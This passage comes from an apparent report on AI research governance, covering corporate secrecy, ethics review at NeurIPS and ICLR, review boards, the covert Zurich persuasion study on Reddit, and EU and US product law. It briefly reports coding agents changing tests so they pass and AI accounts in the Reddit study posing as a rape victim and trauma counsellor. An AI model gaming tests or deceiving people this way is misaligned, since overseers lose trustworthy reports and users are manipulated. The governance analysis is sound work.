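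This is one person's account of a painful departure. Microsoft has not responded to it publicly, and Mint's *Who is John Langford?* reports that the group's web page describes it as part of Microsoft AI and still doing frontier research. In a March 2026 memo quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*, chief executive Satya Nadella asked for both models with "real product impact" and the next research breakthroughs.

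### What companies keep to themselves

Competition also gives companies a reason to publish less. In 2025, former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the laboratory was withholding research for Google's strategic advantage. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said the laboratory had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If they are right, the limits applied not only to trade secrets but also to some of the papers that customers and regulators would most want to read.

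Houssard's data suggest that company researchers also depend less on peer review. In the sample, 23.2% of papers by academic teams went from a first online version to full publication, compared with 14.3% by mixed teams and 4.7% by purely industrial ones. Academics need publications for their careers, while company researchers can submit a few papers to prestigious venues and leave the rest online.

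Even when a company invites evaluators in, they may be unable to publish what they see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

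Companies sometimes give up a competitive advantage. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. However, both companies chose what to release and when, and pretraining loss does not measure how a model behaves in a hospital or a bank.

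### Learning from use

Companies also have a scientific argument for working close to a product. Chen says that deployment strengthens OpenAI's research by bringing faster feedback and more rigour. Users also bring problems that nobody thought of when writing a benchmark. In another post on the same blog, for example, Langford describes using Claude to prepare a new release of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine learning program with about 150 issues to deal with. Langford warns that coding agents sometimes avoid a hard problem by dismissing it as an old one, or by changing a test so that it passes. On a benchmark that checks only whether the tests pass, changing the test could count as a success.

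Langford also proposes turning such failures into better tests. Developers would record everything a model reads and writes. After an incident, investigators would find where the model made the wrong choice, give a new model the same history up to that point, and see whether it makes the same choice. This could expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, because a model trained never to start a crime might still continue one. However, these tests can only be built after an incident, in which someone may be hurt.

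How much harm this involves depends on how many people use the system while its developer is still learning. A trial with 1,000 people would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. A release to 300,000 people would produce about three cases on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A release to 800 million, roughly the number who used ChatGPT when the Financial Times article appeared, would produce about 8,000. A gradual release can therefore give the developer much of the information with a small fraction of the harm, provided that somebody is looking for the harm and recognises it.

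Some harms are hard to recognise. Andrea Vallone, who led research at OpenAI on how its models should behave, left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with the move told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given Vallone an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment. An hour of laboratory testing would be unlikely to reveal an attachment that grows over months, so deployment probably did teach OpenAI something about the problem. But a person who has become dependent on a chatbot comes back every day, and so looks like a satisfied customer in a company's usage figures. If the two people's account is accurate, learning about the problem also did not give Vallone the means to solve it.

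The users in such a case did not volunteer for a study. A hospital can collect some of the same feedback with much less risk by running its report-sorting model in the background for a few months, without anyone acting on the results. This trial would show how well the model sorts the hospital's own reports, but not whether staff would become careless once they relied on it. The hospital could learn that only by putting the model into real use, which is much easier to justify after the trial.

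Deployment can improve research, but this does not justify releasing an untested system. The benefit to science also depends on who sees the results. When a company keeps its usage data private, its own researchers learn from its customers' problems, while other researchers have to rediscover them.

### Forces that pull the other way

Companies still fund a great deal of research. Epoch AI compared the research and development budgets of three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used a minority of the compute at each. This makes Chen's claim about OpenAI more plausible, but an experiment may still be short-term preparation for the next product.

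Researchers who cannot do long-term work at one company can move to another organisation or start their own. Tworek left OpenAI to pursue "types of research that are hard to do" there. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had already co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, which planned to release no product until it had built a safe system more capable than people. Langford mentions a new AI safety nonprofit founded by Adam Kalai. Such organisations can ignore product cycles as long as their backers allow it, but the Allen Institute's experience shows that even a nonprofit's backers can change their minds.

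There is also a commercial case for long-term research. In *Headroom for AI development*, Langford recalls that speech-recognition researchers spent decades on one technique, the hidden Markov model, before deep learning overtook it. Langford believes that today's companies are making a similar mistake, and cites experiments at ByteDance on a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design that people at AI Frontiers had worked on. Judging by these experiments, the variant might match a model twice its size, which could save much of the cost of training and running it. Langford writes that at Microsoft AI it was impossible even to get such innovations seriously considered.

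## Ethics review of papers and of studies on people

Conference ethics review and institutional review boards both developed around academic research, and much applied work never goes through either. Conferences review only the papers that researchers submit, usually once the work is finished, and boards review only the studies that meet a legal definition of research on people.

### How a conference reviews ethics

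At NeurIPS, the ordinary reviewers look for breaches of the conference's code of ethics while they judge a paper's technical merit. Any of them can flag a concern, such as personal data that the authors collected without permission. Ethics reviewers then read the flagged paper, comment on its risks and suggest ways to reduce them. In 2026 NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. Ethics reviewers only advise, and the programme committee, which consists of the ordinary reviewers and the chairs who oversee them, decides whether to accept the paper.

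In 2020, NeurIPS introduced ethics review and required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report that the organisers consulted ethics advisers only about flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. There were 13 such papers, in a year when the conference accepted roughly 1,900. It rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets.

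NeurIPS's rules on rejecting papers over ethics were confusing. According to one official page, the conference would not reject a paper solely for its impact statement, but according to another, it might reject papers on ethical grounds (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*).

The statements were short. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 of them and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% of authors in effect opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, whose statements were also longer on average (203 words against 117). This makes sense, because someone who builds a model for tumour scans knows who could get hurt, while the inventor of a general algorithm may have no particular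 use in mind. Some authors in Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample of 300 wrote that the consequences of their work were hard to discuss because they depended on the application. So the statements probably worked best for applied papers, which made up 15% of the conference's papers.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors state whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers said they made the change because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. That year they again accepted several papers on conditions, but rejected only one on ethical grounds. Under the 2026 rules, NeurIPS may reject a paper for a gross violation of its code "in rare situations", and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. It does not publicly label flagged papers. If a paper is accepted, its authors may choose to publish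 its ethics review. Outsiders have no easy way to learn what reviewers objected to in papers whose reviews are unpublished.

### What authors do after a flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced what happens to papers that are flagged for ethics concerns and then rejected or withdrawn. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They then searched a large publication database for later versions of these papers, allowing for new titles and co-authors, and checked the 601 best matches by hand. They found that 446 papers had clearly been resubmitted or published elsewhere.

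For each paper, the researchers located the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. In 217 cases they saw no change related to the concern. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms or softening a claim. These two groups make up 83% of the resubmissions. In the remaining 76 papers, the authors had changed their methods (such as the data, model or experiments), their procedures (such as consent or access to the data), or both. Some removed details that identified people, and others added a safety evaluation or sought approval from an institutional review board.

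Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected and those reviewers no longer had any influence over it. In most cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. One author told the researchers about rewriting the introduction and abstract while leaving the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip. Another accepted several concerns as fair but thought the main criticism was about presentation.

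The 83% figure is not a failure rate for ethics review, because authors who abandon a project over a flag leave no resubmission to find, and those are the projects a flag affects most. Nishi and colleagues found no later version of about three-quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers, though not necessarily because of the flags. They also did not follow the other 641 flagged papers, whose reviewers may have had more influence because acceptance was still possible. In six of the 25 histories, the authors had little to change because the relevant safeguard was already in place. However, some of the 76 papers with real changes may have changed for unrelated reasons. The interviews are weaker evidence than the comparison of papers, because only three of the 25 invited authors took part.

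Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but ICLR also received far more papers, so the rise doesn't show that reviewers became more vigilant. Nishi and colleagues give no yearly submission totals. The share of papers with a flag would have roughly doubled if submissions grew fivefold, and hardly changed if they grew tenfold.

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that ethics flags should follow a paper to its next conference. Authors would confidentially disclose the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reconsider the concern without revealing the earlier review to the ordinary reviewers. Authors could no longer escape a valid objection just by drawing a panel that overlooks it, but they would also have to answer mistaken objections twice. The scheme relies on honest disclosure, and it would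 not stop researchers from sending a flagged paper on a diagnostic model to a medical journal that had not joined.

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require a short ethics submission early, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. That is a better time to ask, but a conference the size of NeurIPS would need many more ethics reviewers, and they would spend part of their time on projects that never became papers.

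### What a review board counts as research on people

Institutional review boards already review studies on people before the studies begin. In the United States, they apply the Common Rule, a federal regulation based on the Belmont Report of 1979. That report responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease.

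A project needs board review only if it is research, involves human subjects and does not qualify for an exemption. Research means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

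A hospital might want a model that finds lung nodules in its radiology reports. If it fine-tunes the model on old reports only to improve its own service, the project may not count as research, because it isn't designed to produce generalizable knowledge. If the hospital plans a study but receives the reports with all identifying details removed, the study may not involve human subjects. If the researchers start from identifiable reports, an exemption for existing data can still apply, provided that they record the information so that nobody can readily identify the patients, and do not contact or try to re-identify them. These rules protect the patients whose reports were used to train the model. A review board may never have considered the risk to later patients whose nodules the model misses.

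In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain that the Common Rule covers research *about* a human subject, so a review board such as Stanford's does not count a study about an algorithm as human subjects research. Most AI research there therefore proceeds without board review. Even when a board does review a project, the federal rules instruct it not to count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the study's risks.

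Exempt studies can still have strong protections. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories in experiments that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ruled exempt. Participants consented after being warned that the information might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy received a corrective debriefing before leaving. Research on existing posts often gets less attention. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned approval from an ethics committee.

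Many company experiments fall outside the Common Rule because it applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and a company usually pays for its own. Other laws can apply, for example to clinical trials of medical devices. But a company that shows two versions of a chatbot to different customers generally doesn't need a review board's approval, and it can describe the comparison as product improvement. In 2014 Facebook faced criticism for covertly changing thousands of people's newsfeeds to see how positive and negative posts affected their moods. The journal PNAS had already published the results, and Prunkl and colleagues note that it added an expression of concern only under pressure from the research community.

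Companies can set up their own ethics reviews. Microsoft has run a review programme for research since 2013, and it considers effects on communities as well as individuals. Bernstein and colleagues admired the programme but called such a broad approach rare.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to replies they find convincing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive language models are, without telling anyone on the forum.

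The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says they wanted a real forum because earlier studies had mostly used artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In each condition, language models drafted 16 replies and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the chosen one.

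| Condition | What the model worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
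| Human baseline | Ordinary users' replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but the size of that advantage is less certain than it looks. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478, which could have biased the rates if the deletions were related to the replies. Some of the AI accounts also posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so a delta could reflect sympathy for an invented experience rather than a better argument. Profiling people, perhaps the most intrusive part of the design, made no clear difference, since the personalised replies did only one percentage point better than the generic ones.

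According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university's own account differed. The Washington Post (2025) reported that the committee, part of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, had reviewed the plan in 2024 as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers could not have followed the last part without changing the experiment, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments.

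The committee also had no clear control over the project afterwards. The university told Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only later, so it considered the researchers responsible. The forum's moderators complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A US board would have required an amendment for a change of design. 404 Media also found that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

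The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that the study would have been unfeasible if they had told people about the AI. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics Fiesler had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum may not survive as a place for debate if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

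Individual consent would not fully answer Gilbert's objection, because the damage also affects members who never spoke to a bot. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to include consultation with the community. The moderators were open to consultation and already help researchers who ask first. They contrasted the experiment with a test in which OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to measure how persuasive its models were.

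A stricter committee might have stopped or changed the study. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, listed the usual conditions for studying people without their consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be one that no other method can answer, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

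It is debatable whether another method could have answered the question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This design avoids most of the deception, but participants still know they are in a study, which the Zurich team wanted to prevent.

Even Hurst might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Knowing this would probably have ruled out calling the study low-risk. Plans for studies that use generative AI are generally hard to review because the committee approves a procedure months before the AI writes the actual words. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues had already argued in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that approval before a study is not enough. A committee that read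 the first 50 comments could have seen what kinds of people the accounts claimed to be.

The faculty's ethics commission issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It could not block publication, and in any case considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers then issued a fuller apology, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The public reaction prompted changes that the committee's advice had not, but only after the experiment was over.

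Researchers still publish covert experiments on Reddit. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts to give awards to Reddit users without their consent. One account identified itself as a bot, while another posed as a human fan. An unexpected award is much less risky than a false story about rape. But the researchers considered private messages impractical and planned to debrief users when the study came out, through a public post that many of them may never see.

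### Tying review to funding

The Zurich committee raised the right concerns early but could not enforce its advice. Conference reviewers have some power over publication, but they see the research only after it is done. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, tries to combine early review with the power to enforce it. Researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute do not receive the money until they have completed the review.

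Applicants write a statement about the risks of their project to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain which specific design decisions will reduce those risks. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. After the institute has chosen the proposals it wants to fund, at least two faculty members read each one, including one who knows the field and one who brings a different perspective, perhaps from philosophy or anthropology. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and send comments. If the concern is serious, the researchers have to respond before the panel will recommend funding, although the institute makes the final decision.

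One team, for example, wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with experts in educational equity. If a conference reviewer had raised these points after the trial, they could have asked for little more than a paragraph on limitations.

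In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller ones. It eventually supported every project. Of the researchers with smaller grants who answered a survey, 58% said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only 23 of 35 project leaders replied, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied partly because of the review. The 58% should not be compared with Nishi and colleagues' 17%, because the first figure comes from researchers' own impressions and the second from a comparison of papers. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check projects every year through the grant reports, which could show whether researchers keep their promises.

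By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Panels raised bias in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. They found it more productive to examine a technology in a specific context than by itself. With a proposed cancer test, for instance, they asked whether insurers might use the results to deny coverage. In another case, a team that planned to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that the same tool could help someone design poisons. The researchers consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for addressing misuse in biomedicine.

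Funders can do this on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of every proposal it was considering for funding and used outside experts for those that needed closer attention. But the method works only on researchers who need the grant. The $67 million that Stanford's panels had covered in about four years is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

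The panel's influence also weakens once a technology leaves the university. One team proposed a sensor to detect workers' stress, and both the researchers and the panel worried that oppressive employers could use it for surveillance. The researchers first promised to protect their own data, which did not address what would happen after a company commercialised the sensor. They eventually agreed to explain the design's privacy protections and their importance in every paper from the project. A company that builds its own version can still leave those protections out.

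## Where the law separates research from a product

Stanford's panel could attach conditions to a grant, but it had no authority over a company that later built its own version of the sensor. Product law, by contrast, mostly leaves research alone and imposes duties once somebody supplies the result. For example, a university group may not need a regulator's permission to publish a paper on a model for ranking emergency patients, but a company may have to test the same model, document it and show the results to an outside body before selling it to hospitals.

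In the European Union, the main test is whether somebody has put the system on the market or into use. In the United States, medical device law depends on what the maker intends the software to do. Both tests suit a finished product with one purpose better than a general-purpose model. A developer may use such a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and buyers can use it for almost any task.

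### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a bank that uses a CV-screening tool is the deployer, and the tool's developer is the provider.

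A provider's duties usually begin when it places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A company that sells a triage tool to hospitals places it on the market, while a hospital that builds one for use in its own emergency department puts it into service.

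Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development until a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research, and this exemption continues after researchers start using them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both exclusions unchanged.

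The Article 2(6) exemption depends largely on the words "sole purpose". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads them narrowly, to mean that the developer must have built the system for science and must use it for nothing else. Under recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, any other AI system used for research stays covered. For example, the Act still applies to a commercial chatbot that a chemist uses to plan experiments. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the system is supplied, but the Act does not define either term.

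To distinguish scientific research from product development, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes developing products and scaling up production. These definitions suggest scale and purpose as criteria for AI. Training a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research, while finding a way to use the company's graphics chips more efficiently would be product development.

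The comparison has problems, several of which Pistillo raises. Research can be very large without being product development, as the Large Hadron Collider shows. EU data protection law has a much broader concept of research, which includes technological development and privately funded work and has no limit on scale. A judge who followed that law instead of REACH could exempt a good deal of what AI companies do. Purpose is also hard to establish, since a new learning method may start as an experiment and end up in a product. Stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *guidelines implementing ai act*.

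Publishing a model can end the exemption too. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that uploading a model makes it available on the EU market and so ends the protection of Article 2(6), even though sharing code and models could equally count as part of the research. Machine learning conferences have long encouraged researchers to share their code, so the law could penalise the more open of two groups that did the same work. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the Act excludes many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that are high-risk or prohibited.

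### Trials outside the laboratory

A company cannot avoid the Act by describing a trial on real patients as research, because the research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets separate rules for such tests of high-risk systems. The provider must get the national authority's approval for a test plan, obtain participants' informed consent, and ensure that staff can reverse or ignore the system's recommendations. A test can last six months and may be extended for another six. These safeguards resemble those of a review board, but a product regulator enforces them.

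Article 60 originally covered only a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The 2026 amendments extended it to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices, though device makers must still follow the existing rules on clinical studies.

These rules are less clear about a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a triage model in the background and nobody acts on the results. The trial may well count as real-world testing, because the model would run on current patients outside a laboratory. If it does, the hospital would need a plan and consent, even though a silent trial is one of the safest ways to find out whether the model works there.

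### Who has to test a high-risk system, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in those products is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the AI either has a safety role or is itself the product. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the Commission interprets the Annex I test broadly in its draft guidelines, so the test may cover more products than companies had assumed. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document the system, design it for human oversight and test its accuracy.

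Most of these duties do not apply yet:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent |
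| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

Before the amendments, the high-risk rules were due to apply from two dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legislators postponed both partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed even if the remaining standards are not ready.

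A triage tool can be high-risk by both routes. Its provider then follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the amendments set no separate date for such tools, so a cautious provider would prepare for December 2027. A company that sold at least one unit of a design before the relevant date can keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed against these rules, although medical device law would still apply to it.

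Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys a general chatbot for drafting letters and later tells its nurses to rank emergency patients with it. Because the hospital changed the chatbot's purpose, it has to do the testing that a manufacturer would normally do.

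Few hospitals could do this without help from the chatbot's developer. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider has had to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, or risk a fine. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot in an emergency department, but it also means one sentence in the terms of use could leave a hospital with all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to carry them out.

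A company that builds a triage tool on another developer's model, with that developer's agreement, is in a better position. The two must agree in writing on what information, access and help the developer will provide.

### Intended use in the United States

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from the maker's claims, the software's design and how the maker sells it. A chatbot sold as a writing assistant does not become a medical device just because some doctors ask it about symptoms. Similarly, under FDA rules, the maker of an existing device does not intend a new use merely because it knows that health professionals have adopted one.

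In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including tools for hospital administration and general wellness. It also removed some decision support software for health professionals, subject to four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA added that it generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

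The requirement for independent review is the hardest for a language model to meet. The model can produce a convincing reason for almost any urgency score, and that reason may have little to do with how it chose the score. The nurse may also have only a minute to decide. The FDA has treated software for time-critical decisions as a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check it. A tool that suggests which patients to call back next month might escape FDA review, while a triage tool built on the same model probably would not.

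If the tool is a device, its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Makers of moderate-risk devices most often get permission by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Research is regulated more lightly, but a study of an unapproved device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a review board's approval, and the FDA must also approve the study if the device poses a significant risk. Unlike the Common Rule, these requirements apply to a company that pays for its own research.

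Frequent updates are a problem for this kind of approval because retraining a model in a sense creates a new device. Since 2022, a maker has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how each will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

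For a triage tool, the plan might allow retraining twice a year on records from new hospitals. The maker would test each version on the same 5,000 past visits and release it only if it still caught at least 97% of critical patients, with no large drop for any age group. Extending the tool from adults to children would normally need a new application, because it changes the intended use. The EU has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. A provider that describes the changes at the first assessment does not have to repeat the assessment when it makes them.

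Such a plan works only if the maker controls the changes. If the maker uses a general-purpose model through another company's interface, the model's developer may update or withdraw it. The maker then has to secure a fixed version by contract or test a replacement it did not choose.

### Models that stay inside their developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in explicitly covering developers' internal use of their own models. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments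 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

SB 53 leaves the method to the company, which writes the framework and then has to follow it. The public can read the framework but has no right to see the summaries. The law's threshold may also exclude more models than legislators expected. Going by the training figures in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models may not be frontier models under SB 53, if Anthropic counts operations as the law does. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (risk of large-scale harm) from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

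In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the measures Pistillo quotes, signatories assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risk acceptable. They report how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

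These duties clearly cover the months before a release, but whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases is much less certain. Pistillo argues that it often does, because putting a system into service includes a provider's own use. An American developer that gives an internal coding agent to staff in an EU office has therefore put a system into service. The Act might apply even if the agent runs only in America, as long as staff in the EU use its output.

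The Act applies to general-purpose models only when somebody places them on the market. Pistillo relies on recital 97 to argue that internal use can meet this condition. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Developers rarely give their staff a model without tools or an interface, so most internal use would qualify.

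The best objection comes from the same recital, under which the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it could cover a lot of internal use. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, and one that ranks job applicants would not. A model that helps to design its successor is the hardest case, because the successor may become a product or may stay inside the company.

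Pistillo calls the matter an open question, and the EU's AI Office now has stronger powers to pursue it. The 2026 amendments put the office in charge of most AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine records, and order the company to give access to its systems and explain them. If a company refuses, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

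### One language model in four places

Suppose a large developer trains a language model, describes it in a paper, uses it internally, and sells access through an interface. Another company then builds it into a tool that reads nurses' notes and suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. The table shows who would have to evaluate what once the EU's high-risk rules apply.

| Where the model is | European Union | United States |
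|---|---|---|
| Described in a paper | Nobody, if the researchers keep the model to themselves. Uploading it may place it on the market. | No product regulator. A review board checks any study on people that the federal rules cover. |
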